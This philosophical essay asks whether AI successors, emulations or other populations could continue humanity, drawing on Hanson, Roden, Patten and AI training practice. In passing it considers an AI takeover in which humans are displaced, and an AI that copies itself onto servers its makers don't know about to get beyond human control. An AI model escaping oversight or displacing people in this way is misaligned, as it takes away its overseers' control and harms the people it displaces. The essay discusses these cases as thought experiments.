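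The genomes that Sümer and colleagues studied, from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, came from a small population of modern humans that lived in Europe about 45,000 years ago and had perhaps 300 breeding members. The researchers found no sign that this population contributed ancestry to later people. Given Coop's arithmetic, missing DNA can't prove that they have no living descendants, but some Neanderthals seem to have contributed more ancestry to later people than these modern humans did. Humanity still continued, so whether "they" continued depends on whether we mean this population or its species.

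Modern humans and Neanderthals were not cleanly separated before then either. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* dates some modern-human-like ancestry in Neanderthals to interbreeding around 200,000 years ago. Descent from "us" works best as a criterion when it is clear who counts as "us", and in our own past that was not very clear.

### Adoption and the test cases

An adopted daughter may take her parents' name, learn their trade and raise her own children on their stories. Almost everyone would say that she carries on the family although she does not descend from them, so descent is not necessary for a family to continue. Someone who thinks descent is necessary for humanity to continue can reply that humanity is not a family. Adopted children have human biological parents, so adoption brings nobody into humanity from outside.

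Every child adopted so far has had human ancestors. But a colony of infertile humans could raise infants of an alien species with an origin independent of ours. The infants would learn our languages, call the colonists mother and father, and later raise their own young the same way. If continuing humanity requires human ancestry, humanity in that colony would end with the last colonist. The colonists might well disagree. Piotrowska's account is of genetic parenthood, which they would not claim. They would say that another kind of parenthood can continue humanity, and nothing in the biology of reproduction shows that they are wrong.

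The evolved case passes the descent test easily, perhaps too easily. Myxozoans are microscopic parasites, some only a few cells in size, that descend from relatives of jellyfish and have lost the nerves and muscles their ancestors had. If humans evolved the same way, our descendants a million years from now could be mindless parasites in the gut of a fish, and the chain of reproduction would be intact. If descent is sufficient for continuation, we are also a continuation of the fish from which all land vertebrates descend, and of the single-celled organisms before them. One can accept this as a claim about lineage, but it is much harder to accept as an account of what people hope for when they hope that humanity survives.

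In the severed case, too, each generation descends biologically from the one before. Some people will feel that a great deal has been lost, but newborns today also know nothing of earlier generations, and nobody thinks they have yet to join humanity. The descent criterion explains why newborns already belong, but not why the loss of all shared knowledge should seem such a disaster for humanity.

Whether emulations count as offspring depends on which account of reproduction we use. Griesemer's overlap requirement excludes them, because a scan passes on structure but no living matter. Godfrey-Smith's more permissive view looks more promising, since a scan passes on form much as a retrovirus does. It would not matter that the offspring are software and the parents flesh, since he points out that in many ferns the spores of the familiar plant grow into a small, flat, heart-shaped plant quite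 unlike it. But that small plant produces the familiar one again, whereas no emulation produces a human body. Emulations might also not be offspring at all. If a person can survive as software, as Moravec hoped, the emulations would be the last humans themselves, and their survival would not depend on descent.

The AI systems in the trained case have no human parents. Human engineers built them, but Godfrey-Smith's starting point separates reproduction from the making of artifacts, so they are not biological descendants of humans. The same is true in the takeover case. Hanson's broad sense of "gene" would count these systems as descendants, and so would Roden's notion of wide descent, which allows technical as well as biological production, but neither is limited to biological descent.

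To see how much the biological link matters on its own, suppose a laboratory reads the genomes of a million couples, works out a genome that each couple's child could have had, and synthesises the DNA from bottled chemicals. It puts the DNA into artificial egg cells and grows the babies in artificial wombs. The couples then raise them. No material has passed from parent to child, so under the strict overlap requirement these children do not descend from anyone, and if every later birth happened this way, humanity would end with their parents. Yet doctors could not tell the children from others their age, and their parents would love them just as much.

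It is hard to believe that replacement could be so undetectable and matter so little. A defender of descent can avoid this result by saying that the couples supplied the pattern and the laboratory only carried it out. But then it is enough for human beings to cause a successor in the right way and give it the right form. The defender then has to explain why a genome is the right form and a scanned brain, or a lifetime of human writing, is not.

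## Descent through making

If babies built from bottled chemicals still continue humanity, a successor may only need humans to cause it in the right way and give it the right form. People who build AI systems can claim to do both. Under the making criterion, a population continues us if we produced it, directly or indirectly, and it inherited something from us in the process. Robin Hanson and the philosopher David Roden have each broadened the notion of descent enough to include AI systems, but only Hanson draws conclusions from this about how to treat them.

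### From kicked pebbles to AI

Critics often tell Hanson that AI systems are our descendants only metaphorically, since they have no DNA and don't belong to our species. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies that he means "descendant" literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. The theory, as he states it, applies to anything that tends to cause later things that are similar to it and share that tendency. Those later things are its descendants, and the tendency spreads wherever it can. Evolution through DNA is one special case. Cultural evolution is another, and Hanson thinks it has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

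Under this definition, a thing can leave descendants by lasting, because its later versions resemble it. It can also make its neighbours more like itself, as a teacher does when her pupils pick up her habits. Most importantly for Hanson, it can create new things that resemble it. A woman of sixty is therefore a descendant of herself at thirty, and a teacher's descendants include her pupils as well as her children.

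For Hanson, if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants. They share very few features with you, and friction soon ends the line, so he compares them to infertile mules. An avalanche lasts longer and a nuclear explosion longer still, but both end quickly. A computer virus that copies itself does a little better, especially if it can alter its copies. A novel resembles its author in some ways, and if it leads other writers to produce similar novels, those writers and their books are all her descendants. Hanson ranks advanced AI highest among these examples because it is inheriting as much of our culture as it can hold, and it will be able to hold more.

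Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances. Only inheritance bears directly on whether they continue humanity. The conditions about need and spread conflict, since a being that would flourish anywhere doesn't need much help. The condition about harm counts against the AI systems in the takeover case, because the humans they displace are also descendants of today's humans. Those AI systems would still be our descendants, since Hanson's conditions rank descendants but don't define who is one.

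One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched use of the word. That is probably true, but Hanson can define a term as he likes, as long as he doesn't rely on feelings that belong to its ordinary meaning. The same reader also raised this problem, asking why anyone who cares about having human descendants should care about having AI ones.

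### Why indulge them?

In his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), Hanson starts from two attitudes that he says evolution gives creatures, which he calls rivalry and nurture. Creatures are suspicious of others that compete with them for mates, allies or resources, and more so the stranger those others are. They tolerate their descendants, even when the descendants turn out very different from them. His argument that we should nurture AI systems runs as follows.

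1. Later things that we cause to exist, and that carry on our features, are our descendants.
2. Future AI systems will carry on many of our features, because we are giving those features to them.
3. So future AI systems are our descendants.
4. Natural selection favours creatures that fight their living rivals and indulge their descendants, however different the descendants are.
5. AI systems as capable as humans don't exist yet, so they are not our living rivals.
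6. We should have the attitudes that natural selection favours.
7. So we should indulge future AI systems.

Hanson's argument from a theory of evolution to "Let us indulge them" needs an unstated premise, roughly that we should have the attitudes natural selection favours.

He argues that AI systems are not yet rivals by comparing them with future people living in space. Once there are space people, people on Earth may have reason to compete with them. Today, though, future Earth people and future space people are all equally our descendants, and it would make little sense to stop anyone leaving Earth to protect one group from the other. But a creature can be both a descendant and a rival. If human-level AI arrives while people alive today are still living, it may compete with them and their children, and they can reasonably consider that in advance.

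Hanson concedes part of this in his Quillette essay, writing that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Almost everyone with children could say the same about AI, since machines will probably be better suited than their grandchildren to a world of machine minds. By Hanson's reasoning, they would not be making an evolutionary mistake by opposing AI.

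The unstated premise, that evolutionary success gives us reasons to act, is weaker still. A man who tricked sperm banks into letting him father a thousand children would succeed greatly by the standard of natural selection, yet hardly anyone thinks that men in general have a reason to try it. Couples who use contraception are not mistaken about what they have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls attempts to draw moral guidance from evolution "prescriptive evolutionary ethics", and Hanson's step is one such attempt. Philosophers who take evolution seriously can still reject it. Sterelny and Fraser argue that our best science partly vindicates ordinary moral thinking, but also that there is "no seamless reduction of normative facts to natural facts".

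Hanson could answer that selection will determine the outcome whatever we think about it. In a sentence that a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that if competition goes on long enough, artificial creatures that directly value having more distant descendants will dominate our worlds. This may be right, but predicting that a value will dominate doesn't show that we ought to hold it. The forecast also suggests that we don't directly value having distant descendants ourselves. Most people love particular children and grandchildren, and few feel much about descendants in the abstract.

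Hanson has a better argument that doesn't rely on natural selection as a justification. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. They argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that this would apply to any descendants who change through training or selection, including biological ones, because human culture also makes people's desires pliable. If we are calm about great-great-grandchildren whose values we can't predict, we should explain why unpredictable machines are different. Hanson makes this challenge more pointedly by charging that people are "othering" AI systems.

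Hanson made an earlier version of his argument in response to *Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* reprints that version with some replies. According to one reply, you can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child", but it doesn't follow that we should have the same policies for weapons and viruses as for children. To reach that conclusion about AI, Hanson would have to show that AI systems resemble descendants "on the dimensions that matter". Another reply describes one way they might differ. People often have different values from their ancestors, but they don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. Hanson may doubt that AI systems would have that desire, but that is a disagreement about what the systems will be like, and calling them descendants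 doesn't settle it.

### Descendants in which lineage?

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, disputes a different part of the argument, the claim about what natural selection favours. Hanson uses "gene" broadly to include memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. According to the post, a human being carries many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, and AI systems will inherit our memes but probably not our DNA. The post describes Hanson's claim that people who resist AI are making an evolutionary mistake as one lineage "complaining about competition with another lineage".

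A gene that led its carriers to build machines and then die out would disappear with them, but a habit or an idea might spread much further through those machines. What natural selection favours therefore depends on which lineage we mean, and Hanson's broad definition of a gene obscures this distinction.

The blog also suggests that DNA would probably take priority in a serious conflict, but its separate post on falling birth rates makes this doubtful. That post argues that memes compete with genes for people's time and resources, because learning and spreading culture uses up what could have gone into raising babies, and that memes are gaining the advantage. People who choose a career over a third child are putting culture first, and they aren't obviously wrong to do so.

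A reader of Astral Codex Ten tests this with a story about a famous author. Her child dislikes her and rejects everything she believes, while strangers from all over the country write to say that her books changed their lives. The reader asks whether the author would feel more parental affection for the child or for these "memetic children". Some authors would feel more for the strangers, and others for the child. Neither response is a mistake about evolution, so evolutionary theory can't settle whether we should feel like parents towards AI.

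The blog also argues that under Hanson's definition the gut bacteria we excrete count as our descendants. Hanson could rank them near the pebbles, since they share few of our features. But they would do far better than pebbles on his test of reproducing and spreading in many circumstances, so to rank them that low he would have to give the amount inherited much more weight than success at spreading.

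Another reader, on Overcoming Bias, objects that almost no one will have AI systems as descendants. He asks how people would feel if everyone on Earth were going to descend from a single family of another ethnicity and culture. They might reasonably feel left out, but humanity would continue through that family, as it would if only Iceland survived a plague. So although the objection gives most people a good reason not to regard AI systems as their own children, it does little to show that the systems couldn't continue humanity.

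### Roden's Wide Human

Roden asks what it would take for our descendants to stop being human, without assuming that they would be better or worse than us. Biological descent is too narrow, because the descendants might be uploaded minds, synthetic organisms or AI systems. He also thinks technology has long shaped humans. When people began dairy farming, around 10,000 BC by his dating, they created conditions that favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, and so unintentionally changed their descendants' bodies.

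He therefore distinguishes the species Homo sapiens, which he calls the narrow human, from the Wide Human, the much larger network of people, animals, languages, legal codes, cities and machines that now depend on one another. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to the network's operations. Pets, mobile phones and toothbrushes all belong.

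Roden then defines a wide human descendant as the result of a "technically mediated process" that has one of the following causes:

- A. a part of the Wide Human, which may be biological, technological or a mixture of the two;
- B. a wide human descendant.

Clause A covers the first generation, and clause B adds every later one. Suppose engineers build an AI system, which designs a second, which designs a third. The first qualifies under clause A, and the third qualifies under clause B even if no human ever looked at its design. Roden allows the process to involve technology to any degree, and he means the notion to cover our biological descendants too.

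Wide descent does not make something human. Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. He compares this to an animal going feral, because some part of the network becomes able to function and replicate outside it. This can happen gradually and can remain partial, for instance if some of the new beings could still talk with us.

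As stated, the thesis seems to imply that a discarded mobile phone is posthuman. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) avoids this by allowing only agents to disconnect. He uses "agent" in a minimal sense, for a system that maintains itself, whether or not it is rational or has a sense of right and wrong. Later in the paper, he doubts that any theory of agency could cover all possible agents. If he is right, we might have no principled way to recognise a disconnection even while it was happening.

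Roden defines posthumans as wide descendants that are no longer human, so wide descent alone cannot settle whether a successor continues humanity. Anyone who cites him to show that AI systems would continue humanity has misread him.

### Too many descendants

The claim that wide descent is enough for continuation does not commit anyone to counting a toothbrush as a continuation of humanity, though this is an obvious objection. A toothbrush has wide descent because the factory that makes it is part of the Wide Human. But a continuation has to be a successor population, and toothbrushes are not one because they will never take humanity's place.

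An example with a capable machine is harder to answer. Suppose a mining company builds robots that dig up metal and use it to make more robots. Long after we are gone, they have spread across several planets and are still digging. We made them, they maintain themselves, and they are as much our wide descendants as any AI system could be. They might even hold our old place, since nothing else would be running the Earth. But a person who hoped humanity would survive would take no comfort in them.

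Hanson would reply that inheritance comes in degrees. The robots have inherited some metallurgy and arithmetic, while the AI systems in the trained case would have inherited a large part of our culture. This reply is sensible, and it explains why pebbles are poor descendants. But it means that whether successors continue humanity depends only partly on our having made them. It also depends on how much they inherit from us and which parts. A robot might inherit ten thousand facts about ore and none of our humor. We can't judge whether that is a lot by counting features, so a defender of this view has to say which features matter.

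Asking whether we made a population does help to separate descendants from strangers. The beings in the stranger case may share our values, but nothing we did brought them about, so they are not our descendants in either Hanson's sense or Roden's. Hanson also counts influence on things that already exist, however, so for him they would become partly our descendants if they read our books after they arrived and took up our habits.

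The emulations qualify easily, since human technology produces them and they inherit nearly everything about our minds. The trained case and the takeover case also qualify, so who made the successors can't explain why most people would feel so differently about those two.

### AI systems that build AI systems

There are now real examples of what Roden's clause B describes. PostTrainBench, introduced in March 2026, tests how well an AI system can improve an existing model whose weights are public. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025 and that the best system when the test came out, Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 per cent. By August 2026 Fable 5 had reached 41.8 per cent. Intology's Locus system, running on Opus 5, reached 44.7 per cent, against 34.1 per cent for Opus 5 without special tools. Intology says that the benchmark's developers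 verified its results and checked for cheating. It also says that, with more computing power, Locus trained models that together did better across the tests than the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, that people had tuned to follow instructions.

The improved models are wide descendants of the AI systems that trained them. Machines did not make them alone, because each starts from an existing model, and people chose the task and supplied the computers. Judging by the scores, AI systems are getting much better at one stage of making their successors, but they are still some way from forming a lineage that could continue without us.

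Disconnection requires independence from people. Roden wrote in 2013 that AI systems could not yet disconnect, because they depended on humans to build and maintain them and on other human artefacts to power them. In January 2026 a commenter on Hanson's essay quoted *The Selfish Machine*, in which the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI systems are still domesticated. Biologists call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry grants that some AI systems improve themselves without direct supervision, but notes that people still decide which systems to develop and release. His examples are GPT-4 and GPT-5, so his evidence is older than the PostTrainBench scores, but those scores don't contradict him, because people can still decide whether to use the models that a system trains,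 however well it trains them.

Boudry's test is about control and Roden's is about dependence, so an AI system could pass Boudry's long before Roden's. Suppose a system copied itself onto servers that its makers didn't know about and kept changing its own code. It would be feral in Boudry's sense, because nobody would control its reproduction. But it would still rely on power stations and chip factories that people run, so it would soon stop if those people died.

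Any AI population that outlived us would therefore have to keep the power stations going without people. If independence from people is enough for disconnection, the AI systems in the trained case would be posthuman by the time the last human died, however gently they had treated us. But they might be living in our cities, speaking our languages and following laws that grew out of ours. It would be odd to say they had left the Wide Human when they had kept almost all of it running. One could say instead that the network had continued without its human members. Roden calls biological humans "obligatory" components of today's technical systems, but only "currently", and his definition leaves open whether a network without any humans would still be the Wide Human.

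## Cultural transmission

According to the cultural transmission criterion, a population continues humanity if it receives our culture, uses it and passes it on. AI systems that kept the Wide Human running without us would have inherited much of our culture.

### Generations that start from nothing

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy people will then live. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Finneron-Burns reports that near the end of the paper Frick imagines the severed case, in which humans live in separate generations, each unaware that any earlier one existed. The species survives, Frick writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

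Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives has nothing to regret if the severed generations are as large and as happy as ours would have been. Most people will still feel that something is missing. Finneron-Burns suggests that it is our connection to past and future people and our knowledge of what they have done or will do. The severed people keep all their abilities, so one generation might invent a language and learn to grow wheat. But the next would have to do both again, and no generation could finish what an earlier one had started.

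Frick wrote "a lot", not "all", and he doesn't explain what humanity's survival consists in. His scenario makes it plausible that something valuable disappears when transmission stops, but this is weaker than the claim that humanity ends. Suppose transmission breaks only once, when a disease erases everything people have learned, and the survivors slowly build new languages and customs and pass them on as usual for ten thousand years. If their archaeologists dug up our cities, they would probably call us their forgotten ancestors rather than an earlier humanity that theirs had replaced. So humanity can probably survive a complete loss of culture if descent is unbroken, though the loss would be terrible.

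### Storing, imitating and taking part

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann et al., 2023) defines culture as information that individuals acquire from others through social transmission and that can affect their behaviour. If the last human died and an Arctic vault preserved every book, film and recording ever made, there would be nobody left whose behaviour they could affect, and nobody would say that humanity was carrying on inside the vault.

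A machine could imitate a culture as well as store it. An automatic theatre that performed *Hamlet* every night to empty seats would be imitating, because it would reproduce what people once did regardless of what anyone thought of it. People who take part in a culture use it for their own purposes. A cook leaves the garlic out of her grandmother's recipe because her guests dislike it, and her daughter complains that the old version was better. Both judge what they have received, and each has to justify her judgment to someone who disagrees.

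A successor that only stored or imitated our culture would be more like a record of humanity than a continuation of it. The line between imitating a culture and taking part in it isn't sharp, though, because children imitate long before they take part.

### Who forms the newcomers?

In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), the political theorist Alan Patten tries to distinguish a culture that has changed from one that has ended. He rejects the idea that a culture lasts as long as its central beliefs and values do. Members of any large group disagree about their values, and outsiders share many of those values. If a culture consisted of particular beliefs, it would also end whenever its members changed their minds.

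Patten next considers whether a culture continues if its members' own choices change it. His counterexample is Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon, who freely chooses to move his family to a Spanish-speaking river town because the school there is better. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear. Other Machiguenga people did most to shape the children's beliefs and values in the village, but most of the teachers, employers and neighbours who do so in the town come from the majority.

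Patten therefore proposes the "social lineage account", on which a culture continues to the extent that its members control how some group of newcomers is socialized. Socialization includes everything that shapes people's beliefs and values, such as family, school, work, the media and language. Members control an institution if they hold most of its key positions of power, or if most of the other participants have already been partly socialized into the group elsewhere. The culture continues however much the newcomers then change. Patten thinks Quebec's culture survived the upheavals of the 1950s and 1960s because Quebecers had brought up the generation that overturned the old values.

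Continuation is a weaker relation than identity. Patten notes that the French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although by then they were two cultures. Two AI colonies could likewise both continue human culture without sharing a single culture.

The account also does not require shared ancestry. When a Somali family moves to the United States, attends American schools and watches American television, its members become culturally American even though nobody thought of them as American before. Patten (2013), in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, uses this example against William James Booth, who objected that we must already know which culture is which before we can say whose control counts. Patten replies that people become members of a culture by being formed in it, so nobody has to identify them as members beforehand. This supports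 the hope that AI systems could join us.

Patten's account concerns particular cultures and has to be extended to cover humanity as a whole. Misael's children leave one human culture for another, so human culture in general loses no members. Human culture would end only if humans, and any others they had formed, all stopped forming newcomers. Patten's newcomers are also persons, and a language model may not be a newcomer.

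### How people form a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For a text made up of the pieces x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>, the probability of the whole is

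p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>T</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T−1</sub>),

where each factor is the probability of a piece given all the pieces before it. Training adjusts the parameters to make this product larger. If a writer put "mat" after "the cat sat on the", the model comes to give "mat" a higher probability there.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large AI models to compressed photographs, which keep the broad patterns and lose detail (*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, 2025). They point out that models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare. A people who write a great deal online will therefore influence a model much more than the Machiguenga, whose skill with the bow passed from person to person. AI successors might continue some human cultures well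 and others hardly at all.

When the text is written by humans, its writers form the model at this stage, and developers choose what to include. Few of the writers meant to bring up a machine, but Patten doesn't require that intention, and children also learn a lot from talk that isn't meant for them. A larger difference is that text can't respond to anything the model does, the way a family responds to a child's mistakes.

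People do respond to a language model's own conduct during training on human feedback. According to Farrell and colleagues, tens of thousands of workers rate models' outputs. Developers typically train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This stage of training is the most like an upbringing, because people are judging what the learner itself does. But most of the judgements that reach the language model are the second model's predictions of what a person would have said.

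Some developers also write down the values and conduct they want in a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification. Another model can then do much of the grading of answers against the document. This is similar to a school whose founders write the rules and hire all the teachers from abroad. By Patten's definition, the founders would still have control as long as they held the key positions and could change the rules or dismiss the teachers. They would have less influence on the details than parents who live with their children.

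In another kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. People choose the problems and the scoring but don't have to show the model a solution. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by copying human games and then improved through this kind of training by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, yet Brinkmann and colleagues note that it rediscovered human strategies and then found better ones.

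AlphaGo Zero reveals a gap in the extended account. Its engineers had complete control over its formation, but they passed on almost nothing of the human culture of Go beyond the rules and the aim of winning. Adults can hardly raise a child without showing her how they live, so control over a child's formation includes passing on culture. For machines, we need to add the condition that the people who form them also hand on a good part of what they received. The strategies that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered don't satisfy this condition, however closely they match human ones. Most language models satisfy it much better, because their training starts with human text.

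Models also learn from text that other models have written, and the PostTrainBench results showed that AI systems can already do some of the work of improving other models. People may then do little more than set the aims and decide which models to keep. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a selection process in which human preferences shape how machines behave and machines influence people on a large scale. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly treats machine-written language as a new source of variation from which people and institutions still select.

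Training models on data made by earlier models need not break cultural transmission, because grandparents also rely on the children they raised to bring up their grandchildren. If the first models are members of our culture, our culture continues when they shape later models. Otherwise, socialization ends with us, and training later models on the first models' output would be more like copying from copies of our books.

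### Printing presses or participants?

Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up the knowledge of many buyers and sellers, none of whom needs to understand the whole economy. In the same way, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues deny that the models are agents in the making. They compare the chatbot's apparent personality to the invented characters people have always used to convey information, and call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

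Farrell and colleagues see today's AI models as dependent on humans in much the same way novels are. If this is right, an AI population that outlived us would resemble printing presses running in an empty city. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, remarks that novels seem to depend on humans for their reproduction far more than humans depend on novels, but he thinks advanced AI will be different.

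The article argues from history and reports no experiments. Some of the best evidence for treating models as records of a culture comes from a study by Kozlowski, Kwon and James Evans, one of the article's four authors. The study used a model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate political partisans. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans, 2026) reports that such simulations can forecast the arguments and attitudes of real partisans in later crises. This suggests that a model can absorb much of a culture, including how its members would react to something new. It doesn't show that the model takes part in the culture, since a historian can predict a party's next argument without belonging to the party.

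Farrell and colleagues deny that models take part, mainly because cultural technologies have nothing to transmit unless someone perceives a changing world, revises their beliefs and sets themselves new goals, as people do. In March 2025 they judged AI systems to be "very far" from these capacities, though they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have them. That August, in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various metrics. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, he and Cosma Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about the models they have in mind, but the trained case concerns a population that can run a world without us, and any such population will have to do much more than a library catalogue does.

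Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines already do more than pass culture between people, because they also create new cultural traits, serve as models people learn from, and select what people see. Go is their clearest example. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. Some of the improvement came from copying AlphaGo, but players also began to find moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players.

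In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would preserve a machine's discovery. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through networks in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid early losses. The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were learning algorithms, which practised on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while the humans practised on six in the same time.

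Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. After learning, they recorded their own moves for the next generation.

Only one of the 600 people in the human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Of the 15 mixed populations, 9 kept the strategy through every later generation, and the other 6 learned it but then lost it. By the last generation in the mixed populations, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. About 30 to 50 per cent of the players in each generation also described the strategy in writing. This was a stronger result than the group had obtained in a 2022 experiment. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people in that experiment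 copied an AI system's better solutions, but later learners did not maintain them.

The experiment shows that a machine can start a tradition that people then maintain without it. But the algorithms had learned from the game, not from people, and the strategy passed from machines to humans. A hunter who learns to stalk by watching a leopard may also start a tradition, but that doesn't make the leopard a member of his people. A successor population would have to receive our culture and carry it on.

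The two views are also less opposed than they look. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to have profound cultural effects, as print did, so evidence of such effects doesn't refute them. Evans has endorsed both descriptions. With Guilbeault and Desikan, he calls the same model an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it", and they deliberately leave the tension unresolved. For present purposes, an actor differs from an instrument by engaging in the kind of give and take seen between the cook and her daughter. To take part in our culture, an AI system would have to be able to change what it had received for reasons of its own, defend or abandon the change when others objected, and keep doing so after people had stopped choosing which systems to keep. Nobody has yet been able to observe the last condition, because people still make that choice.

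### The trained, severed and takeover cases

If the AI systems in the trained case can take part in this way, they do well by the criterion. People wrote the material they learned from and chose the norms that shaped them. They need no human ancestors to become members of our culture, just as the Somali family needed no ancestors in the culture it joined. After the last human dies, these systems would still bring up newcomers as members of our culture.

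Even so, they could use only part of what they inherited. Guilbeault and colleagues stress how much of human thought and culture depends on having a body. An AI population might keep all our recipes, lullabies and dances without ever tasting, singing or dancing. It could find new uses for some of this, just as people who have never hunted still enjoy stories about hunters. The rest would be preserved but unused, so these successors would continue much of our culture, but not all of it.

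In the severed case, nobody controls how the next generation is formed, so on Patten's account no culture outlives the generation that made it. The criterion therefore explains the loss that biological descent left unexplained. But if transmission were strictly necessary for continuation, humanity in this case would end and be replaced every generation, which is hard to believe when each generation is born to the previous one.

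The takeover case is the hardest. Its AI systems learned from the same record as those in the trained case, and people shaped them too, though with bad results. Patten explicitly allows newcomers to respond to their upbringing with hostility and rebellion. If the AI systems in the trained case continue our culture, those that took over seem to do so too, even though they reject much of what we valued in it.

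One reply is that a takeover ends a culture on Patten's account, because its members lose control over how newcomers are formed. This assumes that the AI systems were not already members. If they were, the takeover was a coup within our culture, and members still form the newcomers afterwards. If it was instead a conquest by outsiders, it is hard to see how similar training could have made the AI systems in the trained case members. Good behaviour can't explain the difference, since Patten doesn't require it of anyone else.

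Conquest doesn't always end a culture. Booth argued that by Patten's standard the British conquest of New France should have ended French-Canadian culture. Patten answered that occupiers can hold the government while the conquered largely keep control of family life, religion and language, and that this mostly happened in Canada. After the takeover, no humans would be left to maintain their culture this way, but conquerors can also adopt a culture themselves, and some have. Suppose an army kills everyone in a city, moves into their houses, studies in their libraries and keeps their festivals for centuries. The city's culture would survive in some form without its people.

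A defender of the criterion could accept that the takeover continues humanity and add that such a continuation isn't worth having. Patten says something similar about authoritarian elites, who can pass on a culture whether or not it is good that they do. The defender could instead require a peaceful handover. Inheritance law in many places has a similar condition, under which a son who murders his father can't inherit the house. But he is still his father's son, and he keeps what his father taught him. AI systems that took over violently might likewise lose any right to what we leave behind, while the culture they carry would still be ours. Most people would nonetheless say that the takeover had ended humanity, and if they are right, a population can inherit our culture without continuing us.

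## Similarity of minds

An AI takeover would seem to end humanity even if the AI systems kept our culture going. One explanation is that they would have the wrong kind of mind. According to the similarity criterion, a successor population continues humanity if its minds work as ours do.

Minds can be alike in behaviour, in internal organisation or in conscious experience. A schoolgirl and a pocket calculator behave alike when both give 391 as the product of 17 and 23, but their internal organisation differs, because she carries digits from column to column while the calculator works in binary. Presumably only she has any conscious experience of the calculation, such as boredom.

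It also matters where a likeness comes from. Biologists call a likeness between two species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and analogous if each evolved it separately. The bones of a bat's wing are homologous with those of a human arm. The wings of bats and butterflies are analogous, since their last common ancestor had no wings. A language model shares no ancestor with us, but it may have learned human habits from human writing, and that likeness would be much like a homologous one because it would come from us. It may also have developed the same solutions as our brains because it faces some of the same problems, and that kind of likeness could have arisen without us.

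### Choosing as people choose

The most ambitious attempt to match human behaviour so far is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The team then added 0.15 per cent more parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained the new parameters to predict each person's next choice.

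Researchers tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen. A model's error on each choice was −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur's average error was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the actual choice. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those in its training, including one on logical reasoning.

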